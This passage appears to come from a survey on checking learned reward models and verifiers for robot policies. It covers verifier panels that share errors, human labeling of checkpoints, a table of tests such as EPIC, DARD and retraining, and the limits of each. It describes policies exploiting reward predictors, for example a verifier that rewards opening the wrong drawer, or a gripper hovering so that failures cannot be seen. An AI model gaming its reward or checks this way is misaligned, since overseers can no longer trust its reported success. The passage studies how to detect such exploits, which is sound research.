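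The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* suggest that this danger is realistic. Robometer and RoboReward-8B come from different teams and different training sets, yet both rewarded opening the wrong drawer. A panel consisting of RoboReward-8B would probably have approved the policies trained on Robometer. Both models started from the same family of vision-language models, which may partly explain the shared error. Training the same network several times removed the random errors in the two-room grid but not the shared error in Xu and Denil's walker task, so it can't replace a varied panel. To catch errors that come from the data, the camera view or the underlying model, a panel needs a member that doesn't share them, such as a sensor that measures how far each drawer is open.

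A panel can also reject attempts that succeeded. Among the rewritten instructions that Gumbsch and colleagues found, one recognized only 69% of real successes, so a panel using it would reject almost a third of them. Comparing the panel's rejections with those at the first checkpoint helps, but a new, valid way of doing the task could still raise the rejection rate. If a team uses the panel's scores to choose which checkpoint to keep, it also begins to select for the panel's errors.

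Human labels on the policy's latest behaviour can settle these cases. Another of the survey's metrics is the training verifier's error on attempts from the first and last checkpoints, all labeled by people in the same way. This need not take many labels. If a person watches 60 randomly chosen attempts that the verifier accepted and finds no failures, the true share of failures among accepted attempts is probably below 5%. This works only if the person can see the failures, and people could not when the gripper hovered in front of the object.

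### What each test needs

| Test | True reward | New labels | Simulator | Second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | No | No | No | No |
| EPIC | Yes | No | No | No |
| DARD | Yes | No | Yes, or a learned model | No |
| Saliency maps and edited inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Check on initial attempts | No | Yes, unless a simulator sorts them | Optional | No |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | No | To approve the trusted policy | Optional | Yes, for the trusted policy |
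| Verifier panel | No | No | Optional | No |
| Labels on first and last checkpoints | No | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining test | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |

EPIC, DARD and the retraining test are mainly useful for judging a method of training predictors on tasks where the true reward is known. As a partial solution for other tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a reference reward on a large set of human data and measuring other predictors against it. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward, a predictor within 0.10 of the reference is within 0.15 of the true reward. They also suggest grouping predictors that agree with each other and trusting the largest group, but this fails when the predictors in that group share the same errors.

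For a task without a true reward, a team can inspect the predictor and sort the initial policy's attempts before training. Both checks take few resources compared with a training run. Because the policy may still learn a new exploit during training, the team also has to label some of the policy's later behaviour or show it to a panel.

Retraining searches for exploits, but passing it is not conclusive either. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a predictor that ranks A first, C second and B third. A new policy trained on this predictor goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred state. In one of their grid worlds, two rewards have the same best policy if every move works, but different best policies if the agent can slip off a cliff. Retraining in the version without slipping would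 not distinguish the two rewards, although their EPIC distance is 0.27.
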